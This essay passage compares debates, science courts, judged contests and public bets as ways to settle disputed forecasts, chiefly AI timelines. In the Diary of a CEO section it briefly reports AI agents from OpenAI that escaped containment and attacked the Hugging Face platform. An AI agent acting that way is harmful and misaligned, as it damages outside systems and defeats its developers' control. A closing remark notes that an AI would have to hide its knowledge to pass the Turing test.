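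Audiences outside the hall may be harder to persuade. Le Pennec and Pons found that televised election debates had no significant effect on how people voted, and suggested that voters are influenced more by the information they receive all the time. Someone who has followed AI news for years is probably also influenced more by that news than by a single debate. Any change in opinion may also fade, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

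### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates put the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila and Max Tegmark of MIT spoke in favour, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a swing of 3 per cent against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

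Viewers reported an opening vote of 67 to 33 in favour, which would make the final vote about 64 to 36. The exact figures are less certain than the official result suggests. An early count put the final vote at 61 to 39, and the blog Global Nerdy reported a gain of 4 per cent for the opponents. The voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Those who replied may not have been typical of the audience.

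A swing this small does not show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. If each side had converted 9 per cent of the other's supporters, the motion would have lost six points and gained three, a net loss of three points that matches the official result. In total, 9 per cent of the audience would have changed sides. Munk Debates (2023) announced, linking to a news report, that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing.

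The motion was about danger and gave no date or probability, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent could reasonably have voted either way. The speakers also disagreed about dates, but that disagreement did not match their sides on the motion. According to one viewer's summary, Bengio thought superhuman AI was possible within 5 to 20 years, LeCun also thought it possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were missing, and Mitchell did not think it possible in the foreseeable future. A vote against the motion could therefore mean agreement with LeCun's timeline or with Mitchell's quite different one.

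### Debates about dates and danger in 2025 and 2026

None of the more recent events measured a swing in audience votes. Two were largely about AI timelines. In June 2025 Kokotajlo spoke for two hours with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025). According to the published contents, about 16 minutes covered forecasts and 41 covered whether today's methods can overcome gaps in AI's reasoning. Much of the rest was about danger, including three limits that AI development should not cross.

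Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, a year later than he had said at the start of 2025. The episode description wrongly presents this median as a flat prediction of AGI "by 2028". Marcus replied that AI researchers had not solved problems he described in 2001. That is a reason to expect a delay, but not an estimate of how long it would last. The participants also spent about six minutes on when AI would become a superhuman coder. This milestone should come well before AGI, so two probabilities for it could have served as an early indicator.

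Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, discussed AI timelines at Davos in January 2026. The moderator, Economist editor Zanny Minton Beddoes, had chaired a conversation between them a year earlier. She began by reading each man his previous forecast and asking whether he stood by it, a simple step that most of the other moderators could have taken too.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei had predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he still thought the prediction would not be far off. He said AI might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work. Hassabis kept his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought one or two ingredients might be missing, such as the ability to come up with a new hypothesis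 instead of testing an existing one.

The two men also found the crux of their disagreement over dates, which Amodei said was how fast AI companies could "close the loop" on coding, so that AI builds better AI. Hassabis agreed that this might work for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but expected it to be slower in the natural sciences, which need experiments. They reached this point in about half an hour and without a vote, perhaps because neither had an audience to win over. Both did have a commercial interest, since they lead companies that sell AI.

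In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei had said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. The article omitted his qualifiers "might" and "most, maybe". Hassabis's 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade puts his median around 2030, but later in the session he described his timeline as five to ten years, which would mean 2031 to 2036, and nobody asked him which he meant.

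On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Liron Shapira (2026), host of the show Doom Debates, defended three claims against a series of challengers from the audience. The first was that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, and the other two were about why it would be deadly. Each claim had 15 minutes, and when half the audience raised their flags, the next challenger took over.

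The first challenger doubted that superintelligence would arrive before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon, and the audience voted the challenger off as he began his next sentence. Shapira later told another challenger that soon meant within ten years, though he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". He did not find arguing over a few years interesting, and he moved on to the topic of danger after about nine minutes. The audience's flags showed only when people wanted to hear someone else, and Shapira said some were probably a reaction to his own answers.

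The September 2026 debate on The Diary of a CEO covered only the dangers of AI. The Argentine news site Infobae reported that the host, Steven Bartlett, asked four guests to write down the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said extinction is guaranteed if anyone builds a general superintelligence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote "much more" than 10 per cent. The technology critic Ed Zitron wrote zero, and Andrew McAfee of MIT wrote approximately zero.

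Yampolskiy's and Zitron's answers are compatible, although they look very far apart. Yampolskiy's answer assumes that someone builds a superintelligence, while Zitron does not think language models lead to one.

After more than two hours, Zitron raised his figure to 1 per cent. No evidence can change a forecast of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Zitron was probably answering a different question by then. He said he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not machines with a will of their own.

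McAfee reported no change. He accepted that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing the AI agents that attacked the Hugging Face platform in July, and that people, himself included, had underestimated AI progress for years. But he said that for him to call for regulation, an AI would have to take over the driverless taxis in San Francisco and run people over, with nobody able to stop it for a week or a month. A listener learns more about his position from this condition than from his number. But the condition is nearly useless as an early indicator, because even people who are very worried about AI may not expect that event soon.

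### What these events are good for

Staged debates can inform more people than the careful exchanges described earlier, which few will ever read. The Diary of a CEO episode had 1.6 million views within a day. Its viewers heard a sceptic and two alarmed researchers agree that AI companies were behaving recklessly, which they might not have guessed from the envelopes. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that people who voted the same way twice often said they had come to respect the other side's arguments, a change that a swing vote does not record. Organisers do not always take the vote very seriously, and Epstein regards it mainly as a way to add drama.

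Most of these debates are poor tests of a forecast, with or without a vote, because the predictions they left on record are incomplete.

| Event | Prediction | What scoring it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Munk Debate, 2023 | LeCun: language models will soon be obsolete | A date |
| Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025 | Kokotajlo: median of 2028 for AGI | Resolution criteria |
| Davos, 2026 | Amodei: AI might do most or all software engineering in six to 12 months | A probability, and a meaning for "most" |
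| Davos, 2026 | Hassabis: 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade | A test of "all" |
| LessOnline, 2026 | Shapira: superintelligence is coming soon | A probability and one fixed date |
| Diary of a CEO, 2026 | Four probabilities of extinction | A deadline, and somebody left to do the scoring |

LeCun's prediction is hard to judge because it has no date. Two and a half years later, according to Kahn, he was still complaining at Davos that the whole industry was working on language models. That looks bad for the prediction, but he can say that "soon" has not passed.

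Amodei's prediction about software engineers is the first anyone can check, since his 12 months end in January 2027. If AI writes most code by then but people still decide what to build and review the results, both his supporters and his critics will be able to claim they were right.

Hassabis came closest to making a forecast that someone could score, because he gave an event, a probability and a date. But a forecast of 50 per cent earns the same score whether or not the event happens, so it is informative only when compared with someone else's. If Amodei had given the same event a 90 per cent chance, the result would favour him by 1.8 to 1 if it happened by the end of the decade, and Hassabis by 5 to 1 if it did not. Minton Beddoes, who had both men on stage and had just reminded them of their forecasts, could have made this comparison possible just by asking Amodei for his probability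 of the same event.

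## Hearings and judged debates in other scientific disputes

An audience that votes at the end of an evening has little chance to check the debaters' claims. People in other scientific disputes have tried slower procedures, with expert judges, written evidence or a joint experiment. American officials planned a "science court" in 1976, and a later administration considered a public contest over climate science. Two men bet $100,000 each on a debate about the origin of COVID-19, and rival theorists of consciousness agreed to test their theories together.

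### The science court

Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls newspaper advertisements that listed hundreds of scientists against nuclear power one day and hundreds in favour of it another. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a body for such disputes that would separate scientific facts from moral and political questions, keep judges apart from advocates, and publish its findings. He added cross-examination to the proposal in 1975. According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability.

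President Ford's administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, with Mazur as a member, and the task force published a plan for the court in 1976. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose a "case manager" for each. The case managers would state the facts they relied on, and any statement the other side did not challenge would go into the record. They would then cross-examine each other on the rest.

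A referee would keep order. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, able to follow the argument but not involved in it. In an example of Mazur's, they could decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but not how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity. They would write a report listing the agreed facts, their rulings on the disputed ones, and the points on which the evidence allowed no ruling. The task force wrote that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*), but it hoped to give officials a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

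About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic when she arrived, ended up endorsing a trial. Jurs collects objections from others who were harder to persuade. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is already a political judgment. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in selecting judges, since anyone competent to understand a dispute has probably formed a firm view of it. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought adversarial procedure was designed to be fair to the parties rather than to find the truth. Some critics also feared that a "supreme court of science" would silence dissenters, or that readers would take its findings as more certain than the judges intended.

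Casper's objection applies to AI timelines. Whether an AI will pass a certain test by 2030 is a factual question, but a debate about that test will favour a different forecaster than a debate about job losses would. Talbott's objection is also serious, because the people who know most about AI progress tend to work for AI companies or to have published forecasts themselves.

Cross-examination can also be slow. Field cites a similar federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts. It produced over 7,700 pages of transcript and lasted more than ten years, by which time the date predicted in an AI forecast would have passed.

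### Why nobody convened it

By January 1977 the leaders of major scientific societies had endorsed an experiment with the science court. Jimmy Carter had supported the principle during his campaign, but after he replaced Ford, his administration let the plan lapse. Arthur Kantrowitz, who was not a neutral witness because he had proposed the court, thought that elected officials did not want an institution that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they pleased. A later government report gave another reason, that scientific and policy questions probably cannot be separated.

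The best opportunity to try a science court on a real case came in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one in 1977, and a mediator tried to get the utilities and the protesters to agree on a procedure, but they never did. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from this that such a court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once a dispute has reached the public. Kantrowitz replied that the parties had never used his procedure. He also claimed that just the threat of a science court had brought experts together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice.

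In the smaller trials that he and Kantrowitz ran at universities, Mazur noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. The Minnesota protesters fit this pattern. Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* records that their December 1977 newsletter called for a halt to construction and a science court. A forecaster's refusal to debate AI timelines may therefore be a better sign of whose forecasts governments already act on than of how strong the evidence is.

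The university trials were more productive than the national plan. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harm health. The opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings for three years without communicating directly. Mazur asked the two who warned of a hazard to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The first pair rewrote the claims, and the opponents found the new version much clearer. Mazur had wanted to know whether the factual issues could be isolated. The exchange showed that they could, so he stopped there.

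In these trials, adversaries disagreed about fewer facts than expected. Some disputes disappeared when one side made a statement less extreme or more specific. More specific wording can also reveal a disagreement, as it did for Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023.

The few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could resolve, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that judges were probably unnecessary, since they could only report that the question had no answer yet. He thought it would be enough for a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. Field was less sure, arguing that people who benefit from the status quo seldom bargain until they might lose, so it may be important for somebody to have the power to declare the evidence inadequate. Such a ruling would be useful in itself in a debate about timelines, because a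 panel that found no good basis for confining AGI's arrival to a five-year window could tell the audience so, while neither advocate would have a reason to.

Even an accurate panel needs people to accept its rulings. Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, argues from psychological experiments that approval depends on whether people think a tribunal gets the facts right and whether they feel it has heard them. He thinks earlier designs pursued the first at the expense of the second. His design combines argument between the parties with a more active tribunal, and participants preferred it to other proposals for handling scientific evidence. However, Sevier was studying courts of law, and litigants can prefer a procedure that is no more accurate. The idea of a science court keeps returning. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political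 theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes coming across Kantrowitz's proposal and taking it up again.

### The climate red team and unequal evidence

In April 2017 Steven Koonin, a physicist and former official at the US Department of Energy, proposed in The Wall Street Journal that climate science undergo a "red team" exercise. Armed forces use red teams, which play the enemy, to look for weaknesses in their own plans. Koonin's red team would write a critique of an official climate assessment, a blue team would answer it, and the exchange would continue in public under a neutral commission. He argued that official summaries hid uncertainties, and that the public would trust conclusions that had survived determined criticism. Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, liked the idea and suggested televising the exercise.

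Climate scientists answered that peer review already exposes their work to attack. They also objected that when nearly all specialists accept a conclusion and a handful reject it, a debate between two teams of equal size with equal speaking time misleads the audience about the evidence. White House officials stopped the plan, and the exercise never took place.

Half of it happened eight years later, in July 2025, when the Department of Energy published a report by five authors. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen all five, including Koonin. They argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report in support of its proposal to withdraw the legal finding behind its limits on greenhouse gases. More than 85 scientists replied in September with a review of over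 400 pages, in which they accused the five of using evidence selectively and making basic errors. The department dissolved the group that month.

The reply was thorough, but it came after the agency had relied on the report. Koonin's original plan included a commission that would make each side answer the other. Without that commission, readers had a long critique of the official science and a much longer reply to it. Few people have time to read both, and those who don't read either may remember only that scientists disagree.

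Giving both sides equal standing is a smaller problem for AI timelines than for climate science, because specialists' AI forecasts vary so widely. A debate between forecasts of 2030 and 2045 does not promote a fringe view, though one between 2027 and "never" might. But organisers who excluded every unusual forecast could exclude some of the most accurate ones. When AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, a few outlying forecasts proved closer than those of most superforecasters and experts. In the climate dispute, one side has a large body of tested results behind it, whereas nobody has a tested method for predicting AGI.

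### The $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that tackles disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and combining the ratios. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted the bet, staking a large part of his savings, and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at a market in the city. Scott Alexander published the main account of the debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2024. He had a connection to the dispute, since Wilf and Miller had met in the blog's comments.

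Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Both fitted Kantrowitz's idea of experts from neighbouring fields. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides spoke for an hour and a half and then took questions from the judges and each other for three hours. They circulated slides ten days beforehand and answered written questions before they met. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

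The debate was long enough for the judges to follow individual claims to the end. Wilf cited reports of 92 suspicious illnesses before the first market cases. Miller answered that investigators later tested samples from these people and found no COVID-19. He added that infections had been doubling every three and a half days, so an outbreak that began a month earlier would have produced about 250 times as many cases as doctors saw. Wilf replied that the virus might have spread more slowly at first. The audience at a ninety-minute stage debate would probably have heard about the 92 illnesses but not the replies.

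Both judges independently decided in favour of Miller, in written opinions of about 10,000 and 30,000 words. Alexander's estimate of the probability of a natural origin rose from close to 50 per cent before the debate to 90 per cent afterwards.

Nobody can yet say whether the judges were right. Superforecasters who studied the question at about the same time gave a natural origin a 75 per cent probability, but their view is not independent of the debate, which they listed among ten sources they had found especially interesting. A separate survey of 168 scientists also favoured a natural origin. Traders on Manifold initially gave Wilf's side a 70 per cent chance of winning and changed their minds as the recordings came out. However, they were predicting the verdict rather than the origin itself, and Alexander suspects that hints from the participants moved the later prices.

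Two judges offer less protection against a wrong verdict than they seem to, because the same thing can mislead both. Miller had estimated that a sensible judge would side with him 80 per cent of the time. If the judges' mistakes were independent, both would go against him only 4 per cent of the time. But both were watching the same debate, and Miller's greatest fear was that anxiety would keep him awake and he would argue badly. In the extreme case, where anything that misled one judge also misled the other, the risk of both going against him was 20 per cent.

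### What the loser objected to

Wilf accepted the result but didn't change his mind, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak during the debate. Wilf objected mainly to Miller's numbers. Miller had argued that if the virus had leaked and then surfaced at a random place in the city, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing at the market, because about that share of the population worked there. Wilf thought no one should state odds like these outside well-understood fields, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much higher than 1 in 10,000. He added that the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a market outbreak was under the other theory.

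| Assumption | Chance of a market outbreak after a leak | Chance after natural spread | Factor favouring natural spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's odds, with the market certain under natural spread | 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Wilf's ceiling for natural spread | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Wilf's ceiling, and his floor for a leak | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The same fact can therefore count as nearly decisive evidence or almost none, even though the disputants agreed on every observation in the table. Alexander thought Wilf's argument was partly right but still considered the market strong evidence.

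Wilf had deliberately kept his own factors small to allow for error. For the feature of the virus he found most suspicious, he used a factor of only 20 or 30, though he said he could have argued for a million. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf complains that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they settled on something like an average, which rewarded the side with the more extreme figures. If one debater claims a factor of 10,000 and the other says the evidence favours neither side, a factor of 1, a judge who averages the powers of ten ends up with 100. The judges denied that they had based their verdicts on such calculations. Stansifer doubted that the calculation was even appropriate, and had included one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at length.

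Miller also showed a slide that multiplied about twenty improbabilities to get odds of 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ against a leak. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later clarified that he had not meant it seriously. Sevier describes the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of killing two of her babies, where an expert witness made the same mistake in earnest. The witness squared the chance of one unexplained infant death, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million, although genetic or environmental causes could make a second death in the same family more likely. Nobody in court caught the error immediately, and Clark spent more than three years in prison.

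Timeline arguments often multiply the chances of overcoming separate obstacles. A sceptic may list ten obstacles to AGI by 2035 and give AI an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each, for a combined chance of 11 per cent. But an AI that overcame the first five would probably be good at the others, so the true figure could be much higher. Being too cautious to assign very low probabilities also distorts the answer. Alexander imagines a hundred absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Giving each a 1 per cent chance would put the chance of sunrise at little more than one in three.

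Six people wrote down full calculations: the two disputants, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer. Their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude, or about seven orders without Miller's. The four neutral estimates still differed by a factor of 50, enough to turn a probability of 80 per cent into 7 per cent. The neutral observers agreed on the winner only because the evidence looked lopsided to all of them, and in a closer dispute that difference would have put them on opposite sides.

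Wilf's other objection was that Miller was too good. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge, and Wilf admitted in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world. Wilf asked that any future debate take place in writing, with the judges explaining their thinking along the way so that debaters could correct misunderstandings before the verdict. Alexander sympathized with both changes but doubted that they would have altered this result, and Miller declined a rematch.

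Some sceptics objected to the debate on their blogs, even though their side had won. They argued that it spread a conspiracy theory and encouraged rich people to treat an unclaimed prize as proof. Holocaust deniers once offered such a prize, until an Auschwitz survivor sued them and won. Alexander replied that 66 per cent of Americans already believed in a laboratory leak and only 16 per cent in a natural origin, so silence was not keeping the theory obscure. His stronger point was that the debate worked because many intelligent people had not made up their minds and could serve as judges. In a debate on whether the Earth is flat, the only judges acceptable to both sides would be people whose judgment nobody should trust. Many intelligent people are undecided about AI timelines, so suitable judges would be easy to find.

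### The test of two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists who disagreed about consciousness avoided the need for a judge by agreeing on an experiment. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are bound together, and arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading proponents of both theories helped write down each theory's predictions before other researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, collected the data. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters, and published its results in Nature in April 2025.

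Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. The workspace theory implied a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find. Integrated information theory implied that regions at the back would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, which they did not find either.

Neither camp gave up its theory. Each could argue that its failed prediction reflected an auxiliary assumption or a limit of the measurements, not a flaw in the central idea. After the first results appeared in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly in protest at news coverage that presented it as a leading theory. Like the climate scientists, they objected that inclusion in a two-sided contest had given one side more standing than it had earned.

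The theorists' stubbornness matters less because their predictions were registered. Other scientists can see which results each side expected and lose confidence in a theory whose predictions failed. Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration on AI risk left a similar record, but the consciousness researchers had the advantage of being able to produce the deciding events themselves in a laboratory.

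### Disputes about the past and disputes about the future

The origin of the virus is a fact about the past. So is whether chemicals made people ill at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State that Kantrowitz used for one of his university hearings, even if the records are too poor to reveal the answer. A better search or a new witness may decide such disputes, so detailed knowledge is very useful. Miller's command of the early cases would have no equivalent in a debate about AGI, because no amount of research in 2026 can discover when AGI will arrive.

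Judges therefore cannot settle a dispute about timelines as they settled the one between Wilf and Miller. If a panel declared in 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2034 rather than 2045, it would be adding another forecast to the existing ones, and Carro and colleagues' experiments give little reason to expect a better forecast from people who have just heard two speeches. But a panel that published its probability of AGI by 2035 could be scored within nine years, whereas the judges of the Wuhan debate may never be scored, because new evidence may never appear.

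The science court's procedure is best suited to the parts of a timeline dispute that concern the present. Much of the disagreement over METR's report, for example, was about how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research by November 2026, which is a factual question even though the answer is uncertain. Case managers could list the points both sides accept and cross-examine each other on the rest. Judges might also read the evidence that Anthropic redacted, under a promise of confidentiality, which no audience could do. Their finding would not settle whether a 1.7-fold acceleration leads to an intelligence explosion. On that question they would probably have to give the answer Mazur came to expect, which is that nobody has the data yet.

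## Bets as a substitute for debate

Two forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive can bet on it and wait for the result, while a debate panel can't settle the question today. To bet, they have to agree beforehand on a deadline and on what would prove each of them wrong. Speakers in a debate can avoid this. The prospect of having to pay also discourages exaggeration, and being quick with an answer doesn't help either forecaster win.

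However, a bet doesn't require either side to explain its reasoning. If Ann collects $1,000 from Ben in 2030, observers learn whose prediction came true, but they can't tell whether Ann understood the subject or was lucky, and they get no argument to apply to the next question. The $100,000 stake in the COVID-19 dispute was an exception because Wilf and Miller bet on the outcome of a debate.

### What the odds reveal

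On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods who later debated Kokotajlo, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

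At these odds of 10 to 1, each man would expect to break even if his chance of winning equalled his own stake divided by the two stakes together. For Brundage that is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 per cent, and for Marcus it is about 9 per cent. If money were their only motive, Brundage would have to think AI at least 91 per cent likely to succeed, while Marcus could think it 85 per cent likely and still want the bet. The odds are therefore strong evidence of Brundage's opinion but almost no evidence of Marcus's, and the two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

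Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad deal. In January 2025 the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance of winning. At that probability he should expect to lose about $16,000.

Each man has also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the winner only chooses which charities receive the $22,000. The break-even figures stay the same for someone who would have given the money away anyway. But neither man will be poorer for having been wrong, so they are mainly risking their reputations.

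The result could still be good evidence about their views. If Brundage gives AI a 95 per cent chance of success and Marcus gives it 20 per cent, success would favour Brundage's view by almost 5 to 1, and failure would favour Marcus's by 16 to 1. The olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky yielded evidence of only 2 to 1. But nobody can calculate these ratios from the terms of the Brundage–Marcus bet, because they don't include a probability from Marcus.

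### Metals and oil

The most famous bet of this kind was between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, while Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population was outgrowing them. Ehrlich had written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more realistically, to bet on the price of any raw materials Ehrlich chose.

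Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58 per cent of its real value.

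Ehrlich would often have won if the bet had started in another year. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 per cent. The decade the two men chose was among his 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best.

That doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. The 99 periods overlap so much that they amount to only about eleven separate decades. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of ten separate decades, in which Simon would have won five of the ten bets, as well as a single bet over the whole century. On either count, the winner in any one decade was not much more predictable than a coin toss. If prices had a 60 per cent chance of falling under Simon's theory and a 40 per cent chance under Ehrlich's, for example, Simon's win favoured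 his theory by only 1.5 to 1.

Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, cropland per person and the number of species. Simon refused because he had predicted that people's lives would improve, and these were measures of their surroundings. He compared the offer to predicting better performances at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends. But Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes an analysis in which he wins clearly on measures of welfare such as life expectancy, which rose from 66.1 to 68.7 years over the same period. Each man could have won by choosing the measures, so they were mostly disagreeing about which measures to use.

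In 2005 the journalist John Tierney, a friend of Simon's, made a similar bet with Matthew Simmons, the head of an investment bank specialising in energy. Simmons believed that world oil production was about to decline. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel, and he bet $5,000 at even money that it would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney recounts the outcome in a column that the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reprinted as *Economic Optimism?* (2010). The price reached $145 in the summer of 2008, fell below $50 after the financial crisis and averaged about $71 in 2010, after adjustment for inflation. Simmons had died that August, and his colleagues conceded.

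Critics of both bets objected that prices depend on much more than scarcity. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* quotes David Murphy of the energy website The Oil Drum, who thought the bets were faulty because the bettors had assumed that nothing else would change. In the case of oil, for example, the recession cut American consumption by 10 per cent per person, according to Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet*. The article adds that Simmons would have been right if he had predicted only that oil would cost more.

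This is a fair defence of the theory that oil was becoming scarce, but not of Simmons's forecast. He chose the $200 himself, and the price would have had to be almost three times as high for him to win. The size of his error is more informative than the loss itself, but a win-or-lose bet doesn't reward the bettors for reporting it.

The $5,000 was also a doubtful measure of Simmons's confidence. In Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005), the economist James Hamilton pointed out that $5,800 would buy an option to purchase oil at $70 a barrel in December 2010. If oil reached $200, the option would pay $130,000. Hamilton concluded that Simmons was paying for publicity, because he had accepted even money when the market offered about 22 to 1 on a very similar event. Readers replied that Simmons had already staked his bank's reputation on expensive oil. If they were right, his career was better evidence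 of his sincerity than the bet.

Philip Yam raised a different objection in Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010). He argued that an oil shortage, even if unlikely, would do so much damage that governments should prepare for one, and that Tierney's victory was no reason to stop. Likewise, a sceptic who wins bets against early AGI year after year won't have shown that preparing for it was a waste.

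### The Turing test and the offers to Musk

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to charity. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules that are much more detailed than those of most AI bets. Three judges each exchange text messages with a computer and three people, spending two hours on each, without knowing which is which. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

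The ranking condition is hard to meet. Even if the judges could not tell the computer from the people at all, its rank would depend on luck, and it would land in the top half only somewhat more than half the time in any one trial. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they choose may have to decide. But Kurzweil can call for sessions before the final one in 2029, which gives a good computer more than one chance.

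Under such rules, a public claim that a program has passed the Turing test does not settle the bet. In 2014 the organisers of another contest declared a chatbot called Eugene Goostman the first program to pass, but Kurzweil did not claim his winnings, as Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) describes two language models that had convinced people they were human, but to settle the bet they would also have to pass under Kurzweil and Kapor's rules. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of an AI doing so at 85 per cent.

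The result of Kurzweil's bet would be less clear evidence about AGI than it seemed in 2002. The test is meant to detect human-level intelligence, but the judges look for humanlike behavior, so an AI that knows far more than any person has to hide that knowledge to pass. Kurzweil could win by 2029 with a system that still cannot do most jobs, or lose because the best systems were bad at hiding how much they know.

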